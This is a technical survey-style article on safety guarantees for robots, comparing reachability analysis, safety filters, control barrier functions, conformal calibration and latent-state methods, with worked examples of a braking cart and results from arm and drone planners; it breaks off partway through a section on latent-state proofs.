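# Safety guarantees for robots that rely on images, force sensing and contact, compared with reachability analysis

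## What a robot safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A robot safety guarantee is a promise that a given robot will not suffer a given class of failure while certain conditions hold. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) emphasise the conditions as much as the promise in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for overriding dangerous robot actions. They borrow the term "operational design domain" from autonomous driving for the circumstances in which a machine has to work correctly. A driverless car, for example, might have a guarantee that covers dry motorways in daylight but not snow.

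Some of the strongest guarantees come from reachability analysis, which computes the states that a system can or must reach. It can prove that a robot will never enter a failure state if the robot's exact state is available, the robot moves as its model predicts, and the state consists of only a few numbers. The exact state is not available to a robot that works from camera images. Contact, which a robot needs to wipe a table or hand a tool to a person, is hard to model. Most methods for such robots use the vocabulary of reachability analysis, even where they don't provide its proofs.

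### Failure and unavoidable failure

The state s of a robot is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and of the objects around it. The *failure set* contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a collision, a spill, or a contact force above a limit. A *margin function* ℓ(s) assigns each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set. For collisions, this number is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign when the robot and obstacle overlap.

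A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. This state belongs to the *unsafe set*, which some papers call the backward reachable tube. The unsafe set consists of all states from which the robot will fail whatever it does. It includes the failure set and is often much larger.

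Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability finds the unsafe set using a *value function* V(s). *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines V(s) as the best achievable worst case. Each way of acting from state s has a smallest margin that the robot ever meets, and V(s) is the largest of these smallest margins. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

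Nobody can compare all possible futures one by one. The value function, however, obeys an equation that ties each state to its successors, the safety Bellman equation. In the notation of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, it reads:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here a is an action, and f(s, a) is the state that the model predicts one time step later. The action that attains the inner maximum is the safest one, because it leads to the safest future. The outer minimum takes the worse of that future and the present margin, so open space later cannot offset a collision now. The unsafe set consists of all states with V(s) < 0.

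The equation has solutions other than V. For example, any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it, but would classify every state as unsafe. The standard computation therefore starts from V = ℓ at the end of a time horizon and works backwards one step at a time until the values stop changing. On a grid of states, this gives V up to numerical error, but only for systems with up to about six state variables.

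Real robots are also subject to wind, wear and modelling error. Hsu and colleagues represent these as a disturbance, a second input that can take any value within a fixed range. The equation then contains a minimum over disturbances inside the maximum over actions, so the computation becomes a game between the robot and the worst disturbance in that range.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart rolls straight towards a wall at speed v and can brake with deceleration b. Its state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the wall as a line on the floor that the cart must not cross, so d is negative beyond it. The margin is then d.

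Under full braking the cart travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The smallest margin that it meets is the distance left over, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b),

and the cart is unsafe whenever d is less than v²/(2b). At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², the boundary lies 1 m from the wall. A cart 0.8 m away at that speed has a comfortable margin of 0.8 m and a value of −0.2 m: it has hit nothing and is bound to.

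The Bellman equation can be checked by hand at 1.2 m and 2 m/s, where V = 0.2. After 0.1 s of full braking, the cart is 1.01 m away at 1.8 m/s, and V is 1.01 − 0.81 = 0.2. After 0.1 s of coasting, it is 1.0 m away at 2 m/s, and V is 0. The equation takes the larger of these two values, 0.2, and then the smaller of that and the current distance, 1.2. The result is 0.2, which matches the starting value. A disturbance, such as a wet floor that can reduce braking to as little as 1.6 m/s², moves the worst-case boundary at 2 m/s from 1 m to 1.25 m.

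For systems too large for a grid, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, and here the equation needs a change. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, explains that the plain equation is not a contraction: repeated updates need not pull every starting guess towards a single answer. The usual remedy, due to Fisac and colleagues, is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

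This version has exactly one solution, which approaches the true value function as γ approaches 1. For any smaller γ, the solution is too optimistic because it mixes some of the current margin into the forecast. For example, the cart at 0.8 m cannot avoid failure, but with steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.9 its discounted value is about +0.11, which wrongly classifies it as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.16, which correctly classifies it as unsafe. So even a perfectly trained network can put the boundary in the wrong place if γ is too low.

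### Safety filters, backup policies and barrier functions

A *safety filter* checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces or corrects any that it classifies as unsafe, so the controller only has to handle the task. In the simplest scheme, the filter predicts the next state and looks up that state's value. It allows the action if the value is not negative and otherwise switches to a *backup policy*, a behaviour kept in reserve. For the cart at 1.2 m, the filter allows the first 0.1 s of coasting because it leads to V = 0. Another 0.1 s would lead to V = −0.2, so the filter brakes, and the cart stops exactly at the line.

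Reachability analysis computes both V and the best possible backup policy. Many filters don't use V and instead rely on a backup policy written by an engineer. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for such a policy. It must bring the robot from the surrounding states to a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still, within a fixed time and without a failure on the way, and then keep it there. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action if the simulated robot reaches the safe set in time without a failure.

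This takes little computation, but how cautious it is depends on the backup. If the cart's backup brakes at only 1 m/s², the filter intervenes from 2 m at a speed of 2 m/s, although every state between 1 m and 2 m is safe. The filter also brakes a cart that is about to turn into a side corridor, because it tests only the braking manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues identify this reliance on the backup as a common source of needless intervention.

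Switching at the last moment can also make the motion jerky. A *control barrier function* (CBF) intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set, and the controller has to limit how fast it falls. In discrete time, the form that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, the condition is

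h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(state), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

and some available action must satisfy it at every state in the safe set. The guarantee follows in one line: if h starts at zero or above, each step multiplies a non-negative number by a non-negative factor, so h never goes negative. A small α keeps the robot well away from the boundary; α = 1 merely forbids crossing it.

If h = V for the cart, again at 1.2 m and 2 m/s, and α = 0.5, the next value of h must be at least 0.1. Coasting fails this test because it gives 0, but braking at about 1 m/s², half the cart's maximum, passes. A CBF filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed, so here it would brake at half strength. The value function always passes the discrete-time test, because the safest action never lowers V. Finding a valid h is difficult when V can't be computed in practice, and Hsu and colleagues describe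 this as an open problem for complex robots.

### What a camera changes

So far we have taken the cart's distance and speed as given. Suppose now that the distance comes from a camera with an error of at most 0.1 m. When the camera reads 1.05 m, the true distance could be 0.95 m, which is too short for a cart moving at 2 m/s to stop. The filter therefore has to act on readings below 1.1 m. The proof still holds with this extra 10 cm margin, but it now also assumes that the error stays within 0.1 m for every image the camera will ever take.

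Speed is harder to estimate than position, because a single sharp image shows where the cart is but not how fast it moves. Speed can be estimated from two images taken a fifteenth of a second apart, but if each distance can be off by 0.1 m independently, their difference can be off by 0.2 m and the estimated speed by 3 m/s, which makes the estimate useless.

Learned systems often skip the explicit estimate. An *encoder* is a neural network that compresses observations into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*. A *world model* combines an encoder with a second network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Tabbara and colleagues add a decoder that turns latent states back into images. Learned models are attractive because some failures are easy to see but nearly impossible to write down. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag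 of sweets without spilling any, a task for which nobody has a usable formula for ℓ or f. They built a *latent safety filter* by training a classifier on labelled images to serve as ℓ, using the world model in place of f, and learning an approximate V over the latent state.

The guarantee then depends on what the encoder keeps. If it keeps the cart's distance but drops its speed, a cart 1 m away has the same latent state whether it is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.25 m to stop or at 3 m/s and needs 2.25 m. A filter that works from the latent state must treat both cases alike, so no threshold on distance separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. If the cart has a known top speed of 3 m/s, the filter can brake whenever the distance is 2.25 m or less, but it will brake slow carts much earlier than necessary. If speed has no upper limit, no braking distance is enough for every cart.

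Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Latent Safety Filters* how losing information in an encoder differs from ordinary sensor error. The established way to convert an estimation error into a safety margin requires an explicit estimate of the state, with a bound on its error. The set of physical states that share one latent state, called its fiber, may be unbounded, and a sharper camera does not shrink it because the encoder has already discarded the information.

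### What contact changes

In a rigid impact the velocity jumps, so a model needs an extra rule, called a reset map, to give the state just after the impact. In *The Nonsmooth Impact Direction (NSID) of Robotic Systems*, Kirner and Ott (2026) note that such changes build up within a few milliseconds, too fast for controllers running at a few kilohertz to shape. Force can also peak within one control step. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) put the first phase of a human-robot impact at 10–20 ms and say that feedback cannot lower its initial peak, while the camera-based filter of Nakamura and colleagues chooses a new action only every 67 ms.

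### Conformal calibration

A learned filter has no safety proof, but its error rate can still be bounded. Suppose the filter gives each proposed action a danger score and blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets that threshold using data held out from training.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give an example in which a planner steers a simulated ball through a maze. They held out 598 actions known to be hazardous and wanted the filter to let through at most 2 per cent of new hazardous actions. The rule for setting the threshold is to add one to the number of held-out scores, multiply by the permitted rate, round down, and use the score of that rank, counting from the smallest. Two per cent of 599 is 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

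The reasoning assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration data and the new case could trade places without changing their joint distribution. The score of a new hazard is then equally likely to take any of the 599 ranks, so it falls below the 11th smallest calibration score with probability at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent. This bound holds even for a poor network, though a poor network typically blocks more harmless actions.

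The 2 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but a deployed robot has just one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method in control engineering, shows that the true rate for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution when the scores are continuous. With 598 scores and the 11th as threshold, this implies that roughly one calibration set in three produces a filter that misses more than 2 per cent of hazards, though usually only slightly more.

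Low error levels also require a lot of data. The survey's formula requires at least 49 held-out cases for an error level of 2 per cent and 999 for one in a thousand. For a latent safety filter, each case is a recorded hazard, and hazards are the hardest data to collect.

### Five kinds of claim

Papers on robot safety use the word "safe" for at least five different things, and the cart can illustrate most of them.

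The first is a proof from a model. The claim that the cart never crosses the line if it brakes in time covers every starting state and every disturbance in the stated range. The proof assumes the model is correct, including that the cart can brake at 2 m/s² and that its distance and speed are available. It also tends to assume that nothing goes wrong between time steps. Hsu and colleagues warn that this has to be checked separately for discrete-time models.

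In a computed proof over a surrogate, a simpler model replaces the part of the system that is too hard to analyse, and a program checks every case. For the cart, the surrogate could be the rule that a camera reading lies within 0.1 m of the truth, and the program would then check every combination of distance, speed and permitted reading. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian mention an example with learned dynamics, in which Reed and colleagues verified task specifications on a finite abstraction of a latent model. Such a proof covers every case of the surrogate, but it applies to the robot only if the surrogate allows for everything the real camera and scene can do. The cart's proof would no longer apply if low sun threw a single reading off by half a metre.

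Statistical bounds, including conformal ones, need no model of the camera or the physics. They assume instead that future cases resemble the calibration data (formally, that the two are exchangeable), and a robot's own behaviour can break this assumption. For example, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated on random actions and left the extension to planner-proposed actions for future work. Even when every assumption holds, these bounds allow some failures. Hsu and colleagues find that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a car, whose worst situations are too rare to show up in an average.

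An observed failure rate comes from counting failures in trials. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with the bag of sweets, the robot spilled in 4 of 15 runs with their filter and 11 of 15 without it. They state that their practical system lacks formal assurances. The trials tested the real bag, arm and cameras, which no theorem about a latent state can cover. Applying the results to later use assumes that conditions will resemble those in the trials. The estimate is also imprecise, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for 4 failures in 15 runs stretches from about 8 to 55 per cent. Even zero spills in 15 runs would not have ruled out a true rate of 18 per cent.

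For robots that are meant to touch people, or may do so by accident, the safety claim is compliance with a measured limit. The failure set then includes only contact above a certain force. Engineers provoke collisions, record the force and compare it with a limit from a document such as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The claim assumes that harm begins at the limit and that the recorded collisions include the worst ones. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) shows why the second assumption can be hard to meet. Collision force depends on the direction of the blow and the place in the workspace as well as on speed, so an acceptable reading in one place does not guarantee an acceptable reading in another. The paper also treats every potential contact as transient, meaning that the struck body part is free to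 recoil, which is not true of a hand caught between the arm and a table.

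## Reachability proofs when the robot's state is known

School algebra is enough to find the cart's value function. Most other systems need a computer, and robot arms have too many dimensions for the computation to finish. Alternative methods either certify one planned motion at a time or accept a small probability of error.

### Solving for the value function on a grid

Grid solvers usually treat time as continuous. The model is then a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), which gives the rate of change of the state x under the robot's control u and the disturbance d. The value function now also depends on time, because V(x, t) counts only the margins between time t and the end of a horizon T. In place of the safety Bellman equation, it satisfies

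min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

H is the Hamiltonian, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as the rate of change of V along the motion under the best control and the worst disturbance:

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The first term plays the part of the future value in the Bellman equation, and the second that of the present margin.

The cart on the wet floor can be used to check the equation. Full braking there slows it by 1.6 to 2 m/s², and V = d − v²/3.2. Rolling forward reduces d, and therefore V, at the rate v. Braking on the worst grip reduces the speed by 1.6 m/s every second, and each 1 m/s of speed removed adds v/1.6 to V, so braking raises V at the rate v. The two effects cancel, so H is zero. V also does not change with time, so the equation holds.

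For systems with no formula for V, a computer divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from V = ℓ, as *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes. It estimates the slope ∇V from the differences between neighbouring points. Once the values stop changing, they hold for an unlimited horizon. Stopping earlier can classify an unsafe state as safe. The doomed cart from the previous section, 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s on a dry floor, would still be 0.36 m away after 0.25 s of full braking, so a solver with that horizon would classify it as safe.

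The finished grid certifies that from every state with V ≥ 0, some control law keeps the robot out of the failure set for the whole horizon, whatever the disturbance does within its range. It also supplies that law, which applies at each state the control that attains the maximum in H. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026), which extends the method to systems that jump between modes, explains that the disturbance may respond to the robot's current control but not to its future ones. This slight advantage for the disturbance makes the certificate conservative. A negative value means only that the worst disturbance causes failure whatever control the robot uses, so a robot in calm conditions may well avoid failure from such a state.

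The memory needed for the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension and 4 bytes per value, three dimensions need a million values, or 4 MB, and six dimensions need 4 TB. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, so its grid would need 4 × 10²⁸ bytes. Even ten points per dimension, too coarse to represent a narrow gap between two shelves, would take 400 TB. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, call problems beyond five dimensions practically intractable. Six dimensions become feasible on a coarser grid, since 30 points per dimension take about 3 GB.

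Faster computers have done little to change this, because each added dimension multiplies the computation by the number of grid points along it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, from November 2026, still cites exponential growth in computation time as the reason the classical method is limited to low-dimensional systems.

### Enclosing the motions of an arm

Engineers who work on arms have mostly avoided the general problem. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reviews their methods and finds that these usually exploit features specific to arms, such as the chain of rigid links, the volume the links sweep through and the option of braking. A planner built this way does not need the full unsafe set. It checks one short motion that ends at rest, then looks for the next one while the arm executes the first. If it finds none, the arm completes the motion already checked and stops, so every plan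 includes the backup policy described in the previous section.

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) introduced an early planner of this type, ARMTD, which assumes the arm follows its planned trajectory. *Can't Touch This* (2023), by Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, presents ARMOUR, which drops that assumption and allows for uncertainty in the masses of the links and of whatever the gripper holds. ARMOUR chooses from a continuous family of smooth trajectories, each determined by the arm's current state and a parameter k. Each trajectory lasts one second, and the planner has half a second to find the next one.

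To test a trajectory, ARMOUR encloses all positions of the arm in zonotopes. A *zonotope* is a set made of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the coefficients. Suppose a cart moves at a constant speed of 1 + 0.5k m/s, where the planner can choose any k from −1 to 1, and we want its position between 0.4 and 0.5 s. Time in this interval is 0.45 + 0.05x, with x between −1 and 1, so the distance travelled is

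(1 + 0.5k)(0.45 + 0.05x) = 0.45 + 0.225k + 0.05x + 0.025kx.

This expression covers every available speed and every instant in the interval. To check a particular plan, the planner substitutes that plan's k and leaves x free. With k = 1, the cart is between 0.6 and 0.75 m, so it could hit a wall at 0.7 m. Any k below 0.8 keeps it short of the wall. If the cart can also stray from its plan by 1 cm, adding a term of 0.01y accounts for this and lowers the limit on k to 0.76.

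Because x covers the whole interval, the check includes every moment between time steps. For an arm, the positions also depend on sines and cosines of the joint angles. ARMOUR replaces these with polynomials and adds a bound on the error, so the enclosure can be larger than the true swept volume but never smaller.

The straying term comes from a theorem that bounds the arm's tracking error when its controller adds enough torque to counteract the worst mismatch between the assumed and true masses. In the simulations, where each link's mass could differ by 3 per cent from its nominal value, every joint stays within 0.0125 radians (about 0.7 degrees) of its planned angle. A feasible plan therefore comes with a proof that the arm will avoid every listed obstacle and stay within its joint and torque limits for all masses in the stated range.

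Two steps in applying this theorem to a real arm are less well supported than the rest. The error bound needs a lower limit on the eigenvalues of the arm's mass matrix (roughly, on how hard the arm is to accelerate in any direction), and Michaux and colleagues took that limit from a million sampled configurations instead of deriving it. The theorem also assumes continuous feedback, whereas the real arm receives a new command every millisecond and holds it in between. Michaux and colleagues acknowledge that the controller would have to be extended to cover this.

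In 100 simulated scenes with 13 to 40 boxes, ARMOUR reached 92 goals, stopped safely short of the other 8 and never crashed. CHOMP, a widely used planner that penalises closeness to obstacles but does not prove that its plans are safe, reached 87 goals and crashed 13 times, even though it had the exact masses. ARMOUR took 365 ms on average to plan, within its half-second limit, but this was measured on a desktop computer with a large graphics card. In seven harder scenes, such as reaching out of a box or through a small window, ARMOUR completed none when a simple planner supplied waypoints along a straight line and six when a better planner supplied them. It never crashed in these runs. The certificate covers only safety, so an arm that stopped immediately and never moved again would satisfy it.

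Later planners are faster. SPARROWS encloses the links in spheres, which makes distances to obstacles easy to compute. CROWS, by Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, trains a neural network to predict those spheres. Kwon and colleagues compared both with ARMTD on a simulated seven-joint arm among 10, 20 or 40 boxes, with 100 scenes for each number:

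| Planner | Guarantee | Mean planning time with 10 / 20 / 40 boxes | Goals reached out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMTD | proof | 0.24 / 0.38 / 0.51 s | 56 / 17 / 0 |
| SPARROWS | proof | 0.16 / 0.18 / 0.24 s | 87 / 62 / 40 |
| CROWS | statistical | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.21 s | 87 / 58 / 37 |

None of the three collided with anything. cuRobo, a fast planner without a guarantee, collided in 41 of the 100 scenes with 10 boxes.

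CROWS has a weaker guarantee because its network can predict a sphere that is too small. Kwon and colleagues used conformal calibration on 100,000 samples to work out how much to enlarge each sphere so that it covers the true one about 99.9 per cent of the time. The extra radius ranges from 0.05 cm near the base to 0.75 cm at the far end of the arm. All eight spheres are then large enough with a probability of about 99.2 per cent, but only for a single time interval. Adding up the error probabilities over a plan of 50 intervals would leave a guarantee of just 60 per cent. The guarantee may also be weaker for the trajectories the optimiser chooses, because the calibration samples are random, whereas the optimiser searches for trajectories that pass the test and can favour those whose spheres the network has underestimated. CROWS saves 0.02 to 0.03 s per plan over SPARROWS, which has a proof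 and reached as many goals or more. For an arm of this size, the time saved does not seem to justify the weaker guarantee.

ARMOUR and CROWS have run on a real Kinova arm with seven joints. ARMOUR moved a two-pound dumbbell fixed rigidly to the gripper, and the dumbbell's mass was known to within 3 per cent. CROWS moved the arm between various start and goal positions without a collision. These demonstrations show that the planners run fast enough for real hardware, but neither paper reports enough hardware trials to estimate a failure rate.

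*Certifiably Safe Manipulation of Deformable Linear Objects* (2025) extends ARMOUR to plan for an arm that handles deformable objects such as cables. The method predicts an object's shape and tension together.

### Learning the value function

A plan that ends in a stop suits an arm, but a drone or an aircraft cannot simply stop. For such systems, researchers have returned to the value function V and approximated it with a neural network. The best-known tool is DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021. Its network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Lin and Bansal explain that training requires no examples of correct values because the software picks states and times, measures how badly the network's output violates the equation for V there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The memory required depends on how complicated V is rather than on the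 number of grid points.

A small violation at the training points does not limit the error elsewhere, so a trained network is not a safety proof by itself. The errors are easiest to measure in a problem small enough to solve on a grid. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car with three state variables (two for position, one for heading) that had to steer around a circular obstacle. They gave a network the true state and trained it by reinforcement learning, a different method from DeepReach. Compared with the grid solution, the network wrongly classified 1.3 per cent of states as safe. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 244 of 250 starting states, while the exact controller avoids it from all 250.

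*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) proposed a way to correct a DeepReach network. The correction uses the highest value that the network assigns to any state from which its own policy ends in failure. Every state with a higher value is safe under that policy. Finding this maximum exactly would mean checking every state, so the method estimates it from random samples. A single sampled failure state with a high value can eliminate most of the certified set.

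Lin and Bansal's later method tolerates some failures. It relies on *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a requirement on all possible cases with a requirement on a random sample and then bounds how often a new case will violate it. The procedure begins with a set of states that the network considers safe. A computer draws N states at random from this set, simulates the learned policy from each of them and counts the failures, k. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe fraction of the set is at most ε, provided that

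sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true unsafe fraction were exactly ε. When this probability is tiny, an unsafe fraction of ε or more would be very unlikely to produce so few failures. With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so certifying 99.99 per cent of a set with β = 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 368,000 simulated runs. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal calibration gives the same bound.

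The main example has three cars that must avoid one another, with nine state variables in all. In one learned set, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs ended in a collision, which implies with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. Tolerating failures increased the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space's volume, while the certified safety level fell only from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

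Results were worse on a six-dimensional problem in which a rocket had to reach a landing zone without entering forbidden airspace. No part of the original DeepReach solution passed verification at the 99.99 per cent level. Verification was valuable here because the value function had looked usable. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated flights, the certified volume rose from 0 to 0.19.

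Even 99.99 per cent is a much weaker guarantee than a grid solution gives. The bound limits the total volume of unsafe states but doesn't restrict where they are, so they could be where the robot spends most of its time. They could also extend a long way, especially in high dimensions. A cube that fills 0.01 per cent of a larger cube has sides about 5 per cent as long in three dimensions and 36 per cent as long in nine. The simulations also contained no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

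In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) handle more dimensions but accept a higher risk. They simulate a race between two drones, described by twelve state variables. One drone has to overtake the other and fly through a gate without hitting the frame or entering the other's downwash. They simulate paths from 158 pairs of neighbouring starting states and record how far the two paths in each pair drift apart. They then subtract an allowance for this drift from the margins along a path to get a cautious estimate of the path's value. The starting states with a positive estimate form the certified region. During the race, the drone tests further states near the edge of this region and adds those that pass.

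The result holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, but the permitted risk is 10 per cent. Smith and colleagues chose these levels to keep the number of simulations low enough to run in flight, but a full planning step still took 126 ms on average, longer than the 100 ms between control updates. They point out that the 10 per cent applies to states drawn at random for verification, not to the states a drone encounters in a race. A conventional planner takes over outside the certified region, without any guarantee, and did so on 38 per cent of steps. The combined system won more often than the alternatives from 500 simulated starting states, which is useful evidence of performance but does not prove that a drone will not crash.

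### What cameras and contact take away

All these methods assume that the state is available. This is reasonable for an arm's own joints, because encoders measure their angles directly. ARMOUR receives everything else in the scene as a list of fixed obstacles, each with a shape guaranteed to enclose it. Michaux and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not deal with perceiving obstacles. If the list comes from a camera that misses a glass, the proof does not rule out the arm hitting the glass. Michaux and colleagues suggest treating hidden parts of the scene as obstacles, which protects against objects the camera cannot see but not against errors in interpreting the visible parts.

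The methods also need a model whose errors have a known bound. Using images doesn't affect this assumption as long as the model still describes the robot's physics, but contact often violates it. A dumbbell bolted to the gripper changes the arm's mass, and an interval can cover that change. A sticking drawer is harder because it pushes back with a force that depends on friction and stiffness, which may be unknown. In a hard impact, velocity jumps, but the differential equation behind V assumes finite rates of change. Widening the disturbance range to include every such force might leave no safe states. Contact that never breaks is easier to handle. *Serving Time* (2023) plans for an arm that carries an unsecured object, as a waiter carries a glass on a tray, and encloses both the arm's motion and the forces and torques between object and support in polynomial zonotopes.

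Finally, the failure set must be written as a function of the state, which both cameras and contact make difficult. ARMOUR and CROWS count any overlap with an obstacle as failure, so an arm wiping a table would fail at the first touch. A limit on contact force would suit the task better, but joint angles and velocities alone do not determine the force. For spills, as with the bag of sweets, there is no usable formula. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies reachability to a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee past an obstacle, and guards against spilling by limiting joint acceleration. The state consists of six joint angles and six velocities, and does not include how full the cup is.

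## Theorems on what a camera or learned representation can certify

The proofs in the previous section assume the robot's true state is known. A camera supplies only images, which software turns into either an estimate of the state or a latent state. An estimate with a known maximum error still allows a proof, but the safety margin must be wider. Proofs are harder with a latent state, because the encoder may have discarded information that safety depends on. A wider margin can compensate for some of these losses, but others make a proof impossible.

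### Estimates with a known maximum error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted control barrier functions to robots that only have an estimate of their state. They work in continuous time, where the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α h

For most robot models, dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u. Here F(x) is the rate at which h would change without any control, and G(x) is the effect of each unit of control u. The filter has to evaluate these at an estimate x̂, and it knows only that the true state lies within a distance ε of x̂. The measurement-robust condition is therefore stricter:

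F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u − ε(L_F + αL_h + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α h(x̂)

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the function in its subscript can change as the state changes. F can differ by at most εL_F between the estimate and the true state, and the other terms have similar limits. Any action that passes the stricter test at the estimate therefore passes the ordinary test at the true state, so the robot never leaves its safe set.

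Suppose we can set the cart's speed u towards the wall directly. Then h is the distance d, and dh/dt = −u. F and G are constant, so L_F and L_G are zero, and L_h is 1. The condition becomes u ≤ α(d̂ − ε), so the filter limits the speed as if the wall were ε closer than measured. With α = 1 per second and ε = 0.1 m, a reading of 0.5 m permits 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The term with L_G matters when the effect of the control depends on where the robot is, as on a floor with icy patches. It makes the filter more restrictive for strong actions, because their effect is uncertain.

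If the error is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues prove that one always exists if, at every safe state,

ε < max{ ‖G‖ / (2L_G), (F + αh) / (2(L_F + αL_h)) }.

The first term is large where the control has a strong and predictable effect. The second is large where the robot would remain comfortably safe without acting, and it usually shrinks near the edge of the safe set, so the camera often has to be most accurate there. The result assumes unlimited control, which real motors cannot provide. When no available action satisfies the condition, engineers often let the controller violate it at a high penalty, but this gives up the strict guarantee.

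*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined the condition with a backup policy and tested it on a real Segway. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line at 2 m while an onboard stereo camera estimated its position. With an ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 s, although its estimated position stayed on the safe side. With the measurement-robust filter and ε = 0.4 m, neither the Segway nor its estimated position crossed. This single scenario shows that the method runs on hardware (at 250 Hz) but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. The theorem also requires a permitted action at every state in the safe set, and the paper leaves the general proof of this to future work.

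### Where the error bound comes from

Reachability analysis makes a similar assumption when it limits a disturbance to a fixed range. Engineers can often derive that range from physics, for example from the lowest grip a tyre will have on a wet floor. A camera's error is harder to bound because it depends on software and on everything in view. Cosner and colleagues chose an error bound of 0.4 m by comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system. That comparison covers only the images recorded during the test, but the theorem requires the bound to hold for every image the robot will use.

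Dean and colleagues suggest deriving the bound from the density of the training data. If n training images come from states within a distance r of the state x, the error at x is at most

Lr + σ/√n,

where L and σ are constants of the learning method. With L = 0.5, r = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, 25 nearby images give a bound of 0.15, and 100 give 0.10. The images have to be this dense around every safe state, so the number required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, much like the grid in the previous section. Dean and colleagues connect the formula to a high-probability bound for one class of regression models. They also point out that theory in machine learning usually concerns the average error, whereas a safety proof needs a bound at each state.

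The derivation also assumes that the state alone determines the image, which fails if the lighting changes, and that each image comes from only one state, which fails if a pillar hides the cart. In the simulated test, the camera and lamp were fixed, and Dean and colleagues trained on 800 images covering a grid of positions and tilt angles. A Segway with the ordinary filter left its safe set, and one with the robust filter did not. However, the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, just above the maximum of 0.2 that the filter assumed, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

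The later paper *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents a method, tested in simulation, for designing a robust controller without knowing the size of the error. The design no longer needs ε, but the error still limits what the controller can achieve. For example, no controller can stop a cart at a line if the cart could be anywhere.

### Safety proofs for latent states

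With a latent state, there may be no estimate of the physical state whose error can be bounded. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a proof about a latent model can carry over to the physical system. The model error γ is the largest gap, over all states of interest, between the encoded true motion of the system and the motion that the latent model predicts.

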